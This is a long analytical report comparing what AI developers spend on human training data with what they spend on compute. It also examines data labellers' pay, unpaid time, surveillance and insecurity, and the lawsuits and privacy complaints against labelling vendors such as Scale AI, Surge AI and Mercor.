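Zhu and Kang reach a very different ratio. They estimate that the combined 2024 revenue of major vendors was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year. The vendors included Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

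Barber and Denain conclude that laboratories spend far more on compute than on environments. They compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments with OpenAI's projected $19 billion in compute spending, and say the conclusion holds even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

| | Zhu and Kang | Barber and Denain |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | All revenue of several vendors | One developer's possible spending on RL environments |
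| Missing from the data side | Labelling that developers organise themselves | Demonstrations, comparisons and other labels |
| Compute | Final training runs of leading models | All research and development compute at one developer |
| Missing from the compute side | Earlier research, building data centres | Running models for customers |
| Year | 2024 | 2026 |

The two claims can both be true, because a final training run is only part of a developer's research computing. Suppose final runs account for a share f of it, and that Zhu and Kang's ratio is right. Then:

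cost of data / cost of all research compute = 3.1 × f

Data would cost more than research compute only if final runs took up more than about 32 per cent of research compute. If they took up 10 per cent, data would cost 31 per cent as much as research compute.

The ratio of 3.1 is uncertain. Some vendor revenue comes from customers whose models aren't in the compute total, which makes data look more expensive. Some of Mercor's early revenue would also have come from ordinary recruitment, which has the same effect. The data total leaves out in-house labelling, which makes data look less expensive.

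The 2026 figures clearly indicate that human data costs less than research compute as a whole. Six vendors' combined revenue from all their customers is roughly $6.8 billion, about 36 per cent of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research compute alone. Human data may still cost more than the final training run of a particular model, but that is a much narrower claim than the title of Zhu and Kang's post suggests.

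### Two small training projects

Zhu and Kang support their argument with two models whose developers published training details. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 items for reinforcement learning and $500,000 of compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used 600 items and $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made item costs $100.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
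| Items | About 140,000 | 600 |
| Compute | $500,000 | $360 |
| Data at $100 per item | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Data cost divided by compute cost | 28 | 167 |
| Compute per item | $3.57 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang say the $14 million is what the data would have cost if people had labelled every item. MiniMax's report doesn't give its actual labelling costs, which could have been far lower if a model produced most of the items.

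The last row gives the price per item at which data and compute would cost the same. Zhu and Kang point out that their conclusion holds even if $100 is ten times too high, since data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as compute. But Lambert's range for a human preference comparison, from about $1 to more than $10, includes MiniMax-M1's break-even price of $3.57, so whether data costs more than compute for that model depends on the kind of label.

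The row also shows why these projects are a poor guide to the largest developers. SkyRL-SQL used 60 cents of compute per item, while Mechanize estimates $2,400 of compute per task, so even a $2,000 task would cost less than the compute used on it. After ryan_greenblatt's reductions, the estimate falls to $80, which is still more than 100 times SkyRL-SQL's figure.

### The 88-fold growth figure

Zhu and Kang also report that data labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue faster than any company before it. They don't expect such growth to continue.

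Total spending is very unlikely to have grown 88-fold from 2023 to 2024. Scale AI's revenue alone was about $870 million in 2024. If that had been the entire market, 88-fold growth would mean that all vendors together took in only about $10 million in 2023. Even a 2024 market of $2 billion would imply less than $23 million in 2023.

Mercor could not have had such a large effect on the total either. If Scale AI's revenue had stayed at $870 million in both years while Mercor's rose from $1 million to $100 million, their combined revenue would have grown by 11 per cent. A factor near 88 is easier to get by averaging companies' growth rates without weighting them by size, which lets a very small company dominate the average. Spending on human data clearly grew quickly, but this factor cannot be used to estimate how fast.

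### What the pretraining text would have cost

Kandpal and Raffel ask what developers would have had to pay people to write all the text used to train their models. Most of this text is ordinary writing that a model learns from before fine-tuning, and developers usually collect it from the web without paying the writers.

Their estimate is deliberately low. They assume that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

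cost of text = number of words / (30 × 60) × $3.85

A trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. According to the paper itself, writing it at this speed would have taken two hours, but it actually took considerably longer. The same method puts the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but producing its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

They applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated training costs from hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The figure for GPT-4 is 300 times. They summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000.

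They also compared the cost with the revenue of ten organisations that train such models. Paying for the text would take more than 10 per cent of a year's revenue at eight of them, and more than the whole year's revenue at three.

The estimate assumes low wages and fast writing, so realistic figures would only raise the total. This strengthens the argument that writers have gone unpaid for very valuable work. But the total is a replacement cost, the amount needed to produce the text again. Like the $14 million for MiniMax-M1, it isn't money that a developer spent, so adding it to vendors' revenue wouldn't show how much human data costs.

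Kandpal and Raffel's formula also bases cost on the number of words, but most of the cost of fine-tuning data comes from expertise and checking. InstructGPT's demonstrations contained roughly 420,000 words, for which the formula gives a cost of about $900. That is less than the cost of paying someone $110 an hour to write one ProfBench task.

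## What surveys, interviews and reporting show about working conditions

An advertised wage covers only the hours a vendor agrees to pay for, so someone has to ask labellers how many hours go unpaid and what the work is like. Vendors don't publish lists of their workers, so nobody can draw a random sample, and confidentiality agreements discourage workers from talking. Unions, researchers and journalists have therefore relied on volunteers, who are probably more likely than other workers to have a complaint. Their accounts are good evidence that a practice exists, but they can't reliably show how common it is.

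### Outsourced work in lower-wage countries

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, looked at 30 vendors that large technology companies use. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour is in countries with lower wages.

In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan employees of Sama, an outsourcing company, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would detect such text. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

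Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* reports that people in Asia, Latin America and Africa who label data through platforms or firms like Sama earn less than $2 an hour. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimated median of $1.77 an hour for Mechanical Turk. Both figures cover many kinds of labelling, so they are a poor guide to what fine-tuning work pays in 2026.

More recent testimony comes from the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers document their own workplaces in reports, comic strips and other forms. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, workers in Nairobi describe taking dangerous drugs to cope with reviewing graphic violence every day without adequate mental health support. A Venezuelan contributor, Alexis Chávez, received his pay in gift cards, which he could turn into usable money only through complicated exchanges. Tech Policy Press'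 *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* describes another contributor who had nightmares about doing the work and wondered how it affected the people who had really done it.

The project adapts a method from 1880, when Karl Marx wrote 100 questions for workers about their jobs. Workers are likely to know what to ask each other, and may be more open with a colleague than with a stranger. But contributors choose which stories to tell, so the project can't show what share of labellers suffer this kind of harm. Some of them also moderate social media, which can be just as disturbing but is a different job from training a language model.

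### Generalists in the United States

The most detailed figures on American labellers come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity released in September 2025. The two groups tested their questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents who had volunteered to say more. The most common employers were the vendors Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

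The 160 respondents weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A union that hopes to organise these workers is also likely to reach the discontented ones first. The respondents' jobs included rating search results and moderating content as well as training chatbots.

The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The hourly wage was about half the industry average of $31, though a few high earners can raise an average without affecting a median. The median was $14.60 for part-time employees and $21 for full-time employees. It was also about $21 for independent contractors, but only 21 of them gave a usable figure.

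| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at the computer for tasks at least three hours a week | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Receive no pay for taking qualification tests | 53% |
| Have health insurance from the employer | 23% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Have had a suspension from work | 31% |

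Eighty-eight per cent of workers who had been suspended received no pay while suspended. One worker on Outlier, which Scale AI operates, lost access for three months for "violating community guidelines". Support staff sent what looked like a template email, and a manager eventually restored the account. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account and that nobody had checked the decision.

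In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46 per cent of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The two groups write that 87 per cent regularly get such tasks, but that figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including those for whom it happens about once a month.

Many respondents wanted to keep these jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home at hours they chose, particularly if they had an illness, a disability or someone to care for. About a third reported a disability. One contractor had gone back to online work after catching Covid three times while working on a campus. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania works while her daughter plays or naps, because she couldn't afford the childcare she would need to work elsewhere.

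### What an hour pays after the unpaid time

Unpaid hours lower the real wage like this:

effective hourly pay = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Take a labeller with the survey's median pay and hours, who earns $15 × 29 = $435 a week.

| Unpaid hours a week | Total hours | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | $15.00 |
| 3 | 32 | $13.59 |
| 8 | 37 | $11.76 |
| 31 | 60 | $7.25 |

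This labeller's effective pay would fall to the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour only with 31 unpaid hours a week, but many states set a higher minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. If he worked 29 paid hours in a week, about half an hour of unpaid waiting would take his effective pay below the state minimum.

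Only 22 people in the survey had worked out their effective pay, and 16 of them (73 per cent) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are earning very little are more likely to work out their pay, so this share can't be generalised to the other respondents.

Counting every waiting hour as work may also overstate the loss, since someone waiting at home can cook or do the laundry. Whether they can depends on how long a task stays available. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said good work there disappears quickly. Workers left their computers on and started work at three in the morning when well-paid jobs appeared.

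### Specialists on expert platforms

Specialists earn much more per hour, but many don't know if they will have work next week. Dzieza's *你可能會是下個目標* (2026), an English text of the report in which Katya appears, gives much more detail on what happened to her and other Mercor workers. Several of the people he quotes had lost other work before they joined, so a cancelled project hurt them more than it would have hurt someone with a salary.

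Katya enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Her third project was nearly identical, but she also had to find prompts that made the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to also described demands rising while pay and time limits fell.

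On one project, a retail expert's target time for a task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If she still needed eight hours but recorded only three and a half, she would earn 44 per cent of the advertised rate.

The largest pay cut in his report affected about 5,000 workers, who were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project early in November, citing "scope changes". Mercor then invited them to do the same work on a new project at $16 an hour. It had removed the support channels and the workers' ability to message one another, and there were no team leads to ask for help.

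Bianet, a Turkish news site, found a similar pattern in October 2026, though it interviewed only two workers, under pseudonyms. Victoria, a communications specialist, was working on a project for a leading AI developer when the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. She received no pay for tasks that ran over the limit, and the number of workers tripled. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks. Even at $110 an hour, she would earn $330 for those three hours, compared with the $870 that the median labeller in the union's survey would earn in two weeks.

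The other interviewee, Deniz, consulted for the Russian search company Yandex, which pays experts much less than Mercor does but has a reputation for steadier work and good human team leaders. His project lasted two years, but it too ended without notice, in an email to all 30 members of the team.

### Why projects stop and start

People across the industry gave Dzieza an explanation for the pauses and pay cuts, and it fits the way developers buy data in batches. A developer finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to recruit chemists. After they produce a batch, the vendor pauses the project while the developer trains on the data. The developer may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer to make. The original price is now too low, so the vendor cuts the chemists' pay or pushes them to work faster. Or the developer may decide it has enough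 data, or that it wants only organic chemists.

Vendors often get little warning of these changes themselves. A senior employee of one large vendor told Dzieza that a sale can fall through after the company has trained a thousand people. But vendors can pass this risk on to workers by using independent contractors, who cost them almost nothing while waiting for work. Having more contractors than they need also means that someone will always take a new task at once.

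Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that its contracts are for project work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her explanation has some support, because several of the satisfied workers already had another source of income.

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* reports that Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, earns as much from 20 hours a week of training AI as from 40 hours in her main job. A doctor in the same article works 50 to 60 hours a week at a hospital and about ten more for Mercor. In the Wall Street Journal's interviews from January 2026, which Mint carried, a lawyer with her own practice uses the work to fill slow months. Unlike Katya, who lost her rent money when her project was cancelled, people like these lose extra income.

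Some people do well without a second job. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, which would take about 91 hours at $110 an hour. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off motoring journalist, told the Journal that he spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written articles, and that this has improved his own writing.

Several workers said that managers expected them to be available at all hours or to attend compulsory video calls, although the work was supposed to be flexible. The Mercor spokesperson's explanation doesn't account for these complaints, which are more about facing the demands of a full-time job without its security than about having expected one.

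### Monitoring and bonuses

A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris said that Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, recorded his work to the second and prompted him to say whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Mercor uses the software to check that people work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to do the job, because some had been caught using it.

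Generalists have timers too. A fact-checker on Google projects said she had five minutes for each task, was closely monitored, and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

Thomas Le Bonniec spent two years studying Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, for the research collective DiPLab. In Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, he said workers had told him in interviews that Outlier offered a bonus of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves 7.2 minutes per task without any breaks, or 4.8 with eight hours of sleep. The bonus adds 50 cents to a dollar per task, but only for workers who finish all 200.

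DiPLab also found that Outlier's records of keystrokes and mouse movements could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

These recordings also put workers at risk if somebody steals them. After hackers broke into Mercor in 2026, journalists saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The sample included videos that appeared to show workers talking to Mercor's AI systems, and material that referred to Slack messages.

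### What improves with skill

| | Outsourced work in lower-wage countries | Generalists in the United States | Specialists on expert platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Under $2 in older accounts | Median of $15 | About $110 on average at Mercor |
| Unpaid time | – | Waiting, training, tests | Waiting, and work beyond the target time |
| Security | – | Median of one year with the employer, frequent suspensions | Projects end without notice |
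| Surveillance | – | Task timers | Timers and activity tracking |
| Psychological risk | Violent and sexual material | The same material, and money worries | Mostly unpredictable work and constant availability |
| Say over the work | – | Little, with some gains through a union | Little |

The dashes mark gaps in the evidence and don't mean that conditions there are good.

Pay clearly improves with skill, and the kind of psychological risk also seems to change. In the union's survey, employers had asked 70 per cent of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support. Most workers could opt out of such material or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. One Telus worker described seeing videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and thought there might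 be no tasks left for anyone who opted out.

The specialists in Dzieza's reporting seldom mention such material, but they describe the strain of never knowing when work will arrive. A screenwriter he calls Mimi was rushing to finish tasks one evening when her child asked for help finding something for school, and she started screaming.

Bianet reports that researchers at Utrecht University have linked unpredictable online work to anxiety and burnout, but they mostly studied low-paid, simple tasks. Bianet considers the dynamics the same on expert platforms. The interviews make that plausible, but two interviewees are too few to establish it.

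More skilled workers have hardly any more security or control. One reason is that a developer needs a specialist's knowledge only until it has enough data on that subject. Another is that workers have to keep their work secret. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that workers can't demand what they are worth because they aren't allowed to prove what they have done. Specialists can't easily negotiate their contracts either. Laura Kittel, an academic, told the Journal that an AI assistant refused her request to change her contract, which she read as giving away rights to her past and future papers. Mercor says the terms cover only work that a contractor chooses to use in a project.

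Collective bargaining has won some workers improvements in pay and conditions that skill alone has not. Workers who rate Google's search results won a raise in 2023 with a union's help, which took the lowest-paid from about $10 to $14 an hour. In 2024, contractors who work on Google Help negotiated 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks of severance pay and a ban on software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. Both examples come from the union, and the second group had an employer, Accenture, to negotiate with. Independent contractors on an online platform have no such employer and are easier to replace with people elsewhere.

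### Do poor conditions produce poor labels?

Many labellers think their working conditions make the data worse. They can see how people do the work but not how it affects the model, and none of these surveys or interviews measured the accuracy of the labels. Evidence for their view has to come partly from experiments that researchers did for other reasons.

The evidence is strongest for unclear instructions. Only 14 per cent of the union's respondents said their employer made it completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. An AI fact-checker in Florida said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75 per cent of poor or unusable work. That figure is one person's impression, but research supports the general point. In Hartmann's pronoun study, many annotators made the same mistake because of how the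 instructions defined a category. Hakimi and colleagues got more consistent answers when they replaced one vague question with two clearer ones.

Vendors may also give tasks to people who lack the knowledge to do them. In late 2024, Google began encouraging raters who received answers outside their expertise to judge the parts they understood. Earlier, it had encouraged them to pass such answers on. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* mentions people with no medical experience who had to review videos of surgery. A business specialist on Outlier told the union's interviewers that a reviewer with no business background had marked down a response. Skilled outsiders answered only about half as many GPQA questions correctly as specialists did, so a poor match between worker and task can lower accuracy. These accounts don't show how common such mismatches are.

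The evidence on time pressure is weaker. More than half of the respondents with target times said the targets are often too short to do a task accurately. A Telus worker said he was allowed five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and would still be paid for five if he took ten. Workers in that position lose money by being careful, so it is reasonable to infer that some will be less careful. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits in their experiments, and Jain and colleagues found no clear benefit from doubling the pay of accurate raters. Some work may also be slow for no good reason, and a buyer paying by the hour needs a way to notice.

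Time pressure can also lead people to work unrecorded hours. When Chris went over the target time, he stopped the tracking software and kept working for free. The vendor's records would then show that he had met the target. If enough people do this, a vendor could conclude that a task takes less time than it does and cut the target again. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, people who write rubrics often spend 10 hours or more refining a single one. A buyer who thinks a comparable job takes half as long will underestimate the cost of replacing these workers.

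Short targets may also lead workers to use chatbots, which vendors forbid. When her target fell, the retail expert turned off the tracker, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for prompts that would defeat them, and had another chatbot make the prompts sound more human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who trained OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said that managers themselves told workers to ask Google's model Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes. A rater who does this is checking one Gemini answer against another, and may miss any error that appears in both.

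High turnover should reduce accuracy too, though the evidence is again indirect. The raters studied by Jain and colleagues became more accurate with practice. A vendor that replaces its workers every few weeks would lose those gains, unless the improvement came mainly from the better raters choosing to return. Respondents to the union's survey had been with their employer for a median of one year, but they may have changed tasks much more often. One GlobalLogic worker had learned to judge a model's answers for accuracy and tone, and was then given completely different tasks each day.

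The effect of low pay on data quality is hard to separate from the effect of low skill. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, says he received poor data in earlier jobs because vendors paid very little to people without relevant backgrounds. Paying the same people more might not have improved the data. Chen also has a commercial interest in this explanation, since he sells a more expensive alternative.

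A vendor can probably worsen conditions only so far before its clients notice. Developers test the data they buy and can switch to another vendor. Katya saw the $16 project as Mercor's experiment in how little it could pay without damaging the data. If so, the result would depend on the task. A client can quickly spot a badly tagged video, but a careless criterion in a medical rubric may go unnoticed through several reviews.

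### Training a possible replacement

In the union's survey, 52 per cent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed it would replace their own. Some workers had reason to think so from their own tasks. One trainer had rated how well a model rated AI, and a Mercor worker was teaching a model to choose job candidates as a recruiter would.

Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, thought the company's AI tools were far less skilled than her team. The writers' jobs seemed safe because the tools didn't check for all 400 of the team's style rules, but the company then began reducing the rules to about 200. Kirk worries that it will accept lower quality to avoid paying writers, even if the tools never become as good as she is.

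A senior rater at another vendor disagreed, saying that AI could never truly replace their skills and that they expected it to create more jobs than it removed. The lawyer the Journal interviewed finds the work rewarding and says it has taught her the limitations of AI. She doesn't expect AI to replace lawyers, though she is less sure about some legal assistants. Valdes-Dapena worries about job losses but doubts he could prevent them by refusing the work. Mercor's spokeswoman said that many of its experts already see AI as inevitable in their fields and feel responsible for making the models accurate.

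Some of Dzieza's interviewees had already lost work. Chris used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, and later found out that the company was using ChatGPT to do it. Lindsay, a designer in her fifties who worked on the Instagram project, had lost 85 per cent of her usual work within a year. She blames image-generating AI, though clients can have other reasons for spending less.

Labellers can also lose the labelling work once the model has learned enough. A man with a master's degree in linguistics wrote three or four rubrics a week for a year, but by late 2025 he struggled to write even one a week, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. Everyone else on the project was having the same trouble, and the project soon ended.

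Total demand for labelling can keep growing while this happens. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies spending on training data, points out in *Feeding the machine* that if models were learning in the general way developers hope for, they should need less human data as they improve. Instead, developers are spending more than ever, on increasingly specialised data. But new demand for one kind of expert doesn't help another. When the linguist looked for his next project, he saw requests for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

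## What lawsuits, complaints and labour rules establish

If the linguist had been an employee, he could probably have claimed unemployment benefit during those five months. Vendors often treat labellers as independent contractors, who usually can't claim it in the United States. Workers have sued Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor over this practice. The suits have so far produced many unproven allegations and one large settlement, and a settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding who was right.

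### How California decides who is an employee

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat someone as a contractor, a company has to pass the "ABC test", which a law firm that represents workers explains in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The company must prove all three of these points:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice
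- B: the work is outside the company's usual business
- C: the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind

A labelling vendor would probably have the most trouble with B, because labelled data is what it sells. It could argue that its business is running a marketplace where freelancers find clients. Detailed instructions, timers and screenshots count against it on A. The vendor may come closer to meeting C with specialists. A radiologist may have her own practice, but the vendor would still have to show that reading scans and writing rubrics are the same kind of work. Even if it did, it would lose if it failed on B.

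California's Labor Code also exempts some licensed professionals, including lawyers and accountants, from the ABC test while they are practising their profession. For them, courts use an older test that weighs many factors, above all the company's right to control the work. It's unclear whether a lawyer who writes rubrics is practising law, so a ruling in favour of generalists might not help every specialist on the same platform.

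Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and reimbursement for work expenses. Required training generally counts as working time. Employers also pay half of an employee's contributions to Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health schemes, while contractors pay the full amount themselves.

The minimum wage matters even to well-paid labellers, because California applies it to each hour separately. If an employee earns $110 for an hour of work and then spends an hour on compulsory, unpaid training, they are entitled to at least $16.90, the state minimum in 2026, for the second hour. Federal law generally averages pay over the week, so the same two hours would count as $55 each and comply.

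Federal law also protects employees, but not contractors, who complain together about pay or conditions. SOMO cites media reports from September 2025 that workers at GlobalLogic lost their jobs after raising such concerns.

### The cases against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then automatically reduced or refused payment when a task exceeded its time limit. He also alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

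The time limits make it important whether a labeller is classified as an employee or a contractor. If a labeller on $30 an hour needs an hour for a task with a half-hour limit, and Scale pays only for the half hour, the labeller earns $15 for that hour. A contractor might have agreed to that, but it is below California's minimum wage for employees.

Scale agreed to a $12.5 million settlement while denying liability. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, including those hired through HireArt or Smart Ecosystem, the parent of Scale's platform Remotasks. A judge has given it preliminary approval, so the parties can notify the workers and hear objections before a final decision.

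The settlement is about 1.4 per cent of Scale's reported 2024 revenue and covers claims that go back more than five years. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 workers claimed a share and lawyers took a third, each worker would receive about $833. The law firm King & Siegel reads the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass parts A and B of the test. That is plausible, but the firm is looking for clients with similar claims, and companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

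In a similar dispute, the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million over how it classified Californian drivers between 2016 and 2020, according to KTVU's *Lyft to pay $272.5M in California driver misclassification lawsuit*. Lyft doesn't have to make its drivers employees, because voters approved an exemption for app-based transport and delivery in 2020. That exemption doesn't cover labelling, so vendors may still have to make their current labellers employees.

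Workers also sued Scale in October 2024, after it idled more than 500 people without 60 days' notice. In January 2025, six people who had worked on its Outlier platform filed Schuster v. Scale AI, a proposed class action described in *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. They allege severe psychological harm from material about suicide, bestiality, and violence against women and children.

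According to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*, the complaint alleges that Scale promised counselling but never provided it. Scale disputes the suit. Its spokesman said that training models to prevent harmful content is necessary for safety and that the company doesn't take projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

Chloe Agape, a former Scale worker in New York, sued Scale and HireArt for unpaid wages on 9 May 2025. Gazetteer SF reports that she began as a contractor and later became a full-time employee, paid first by the hour and then by salary. Employees can therefore have pay disputes too, though they have more rights than contractors.

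Surge AI's labellers filed a proposed class action in California on 20 May 2025. They allege that the company deliberately misclassified them to save on labour costs (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). In the seven months before its data breach, Mercor faced three class actions over its use of contractors, according to a New York Magazine report cited by Futurism.

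A federal suit alleges that a company misclassified thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

| Case | Filed | Main claim | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idled workers v. Scale AI | October 2024 | No notice of layoffs | Allegation |
| McKinney v. Scale AI | December 2024 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | Settlement with preliminary approval |
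| Schuster v. Scale AI | January 2025 | Psychological harm | Allegation |
| Agape v. Scale AI | May 2025 | Unpaid wages | Allegation |
| Labellers v. Surge AI | May 2025 | Misclassification | Allegation |
| Three suits against Mercor | By March 2026 | Use of contractors | Allegation |
| Students and others v. a training platform | July 2026 | Misclassification | Allegation |

The US Labor Department had also been investigating Scale, HireArt and the freelance site Upwork, but it dropped the inquiry on the day Agape sued. Eight days earlier, it had told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule that made it harder to classify workers as contractors. That may not be why it dropped the inquiry, and dropping it doesn't mean the department found that the companies had obeyed the law.

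Contracts can also keep disputes out of court. ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm seeking clients among Mercor's contractors, says Mercor's worker agreement contains an arbitration clause. If judges enforce such a clause, workers usually have to bring their claims alone before a private arbitrator, whose decision doesn't settle anyone else's case. SOMO reports that a crowdwork platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. The lack of court findings is therefore weak evidence that vendors have classified workers correctly.

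### Suing the client in Kenya

Kenyan courts have considered the related question of whether a vendor's workers can sue the technology company it serves. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts as an employee of Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. More than 180 other moderators brought a second case in 2023 after losing their jobs. That June, a judge provisionally treated Meta as their true employer, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could proceed against Meta in Kenya.

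Those rulings decided who could be sued and where, but not whether Meta or Sama owed the workers anything. The moderators weren't producing fine-tuning data, but in labelling, too, a developer often sets the work and a vendor employs the people. If the moderators win, developers could find it harder to argue that only their vendors are responsible for working conditions. In July 2023, former workers on Sama's labelling project for OpenAI petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

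### The privacy complaints in Europe

The digital rights group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026. Two were in Austria and one each in France, the Netherlands and Italy, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. noyb alleges that Outlier broke European data protection law, which covers contractors as well as employees.

According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers monitored workers on the platform, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Some trackers came from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn, which noyb says received workers' IP addresses and contact details. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) notes that such transfers don't prove anyone used the data for targeted advertising.

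Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a company called Persona. According to the complaints, Outlier repeated these checks without explanation. Its privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a person last uses the service, or longer if the law requires.

Reuters reports that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the complaints say none received an answer. European law normally gives a company one month to respond, or three for a complicated request, so even a request made at the end of May should have been answered by the end of August. This allegation may be easier to prove because a regulator can check it from the correspondence, without deciding how much monitoring a platform needs.

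Scale rejected the complaints the next day in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said it had told workers about its practices and required their consent, and that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It also said that workers on certain projects choose to switch on a separate tool that records their time and screen activity.

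Outlier's terms for that tool, published in August 2026, allow it to take a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes record video. The terms include a warning that the images may show private messages. Workers switch the tool on themselves, but that doesn't answer noyb's complaint about trackers, which describes different tracking.

Consent may be a weak defence in any case, because European law requires it to be freely given, and someone who can't earn money on a platform without agreeing has little freedom to refuse. Scale might instead argue that it needs some of the data to prevent fraud, which is more convincing for an identity check than for a TikTok tracker. The maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Four per cent of the $2 billion in sales that Scale expected for 2025 would be $80 million.

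noyb also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, the researcher who studied the platform, told Reuters that Italy's data protection authority had fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021 over similar game-like incentives.

### The Mercor breach

The Mercor breach began on 27 March 2026, when attackers tampered with two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) says the attack affected thousands of companies. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the attack on 31 March.

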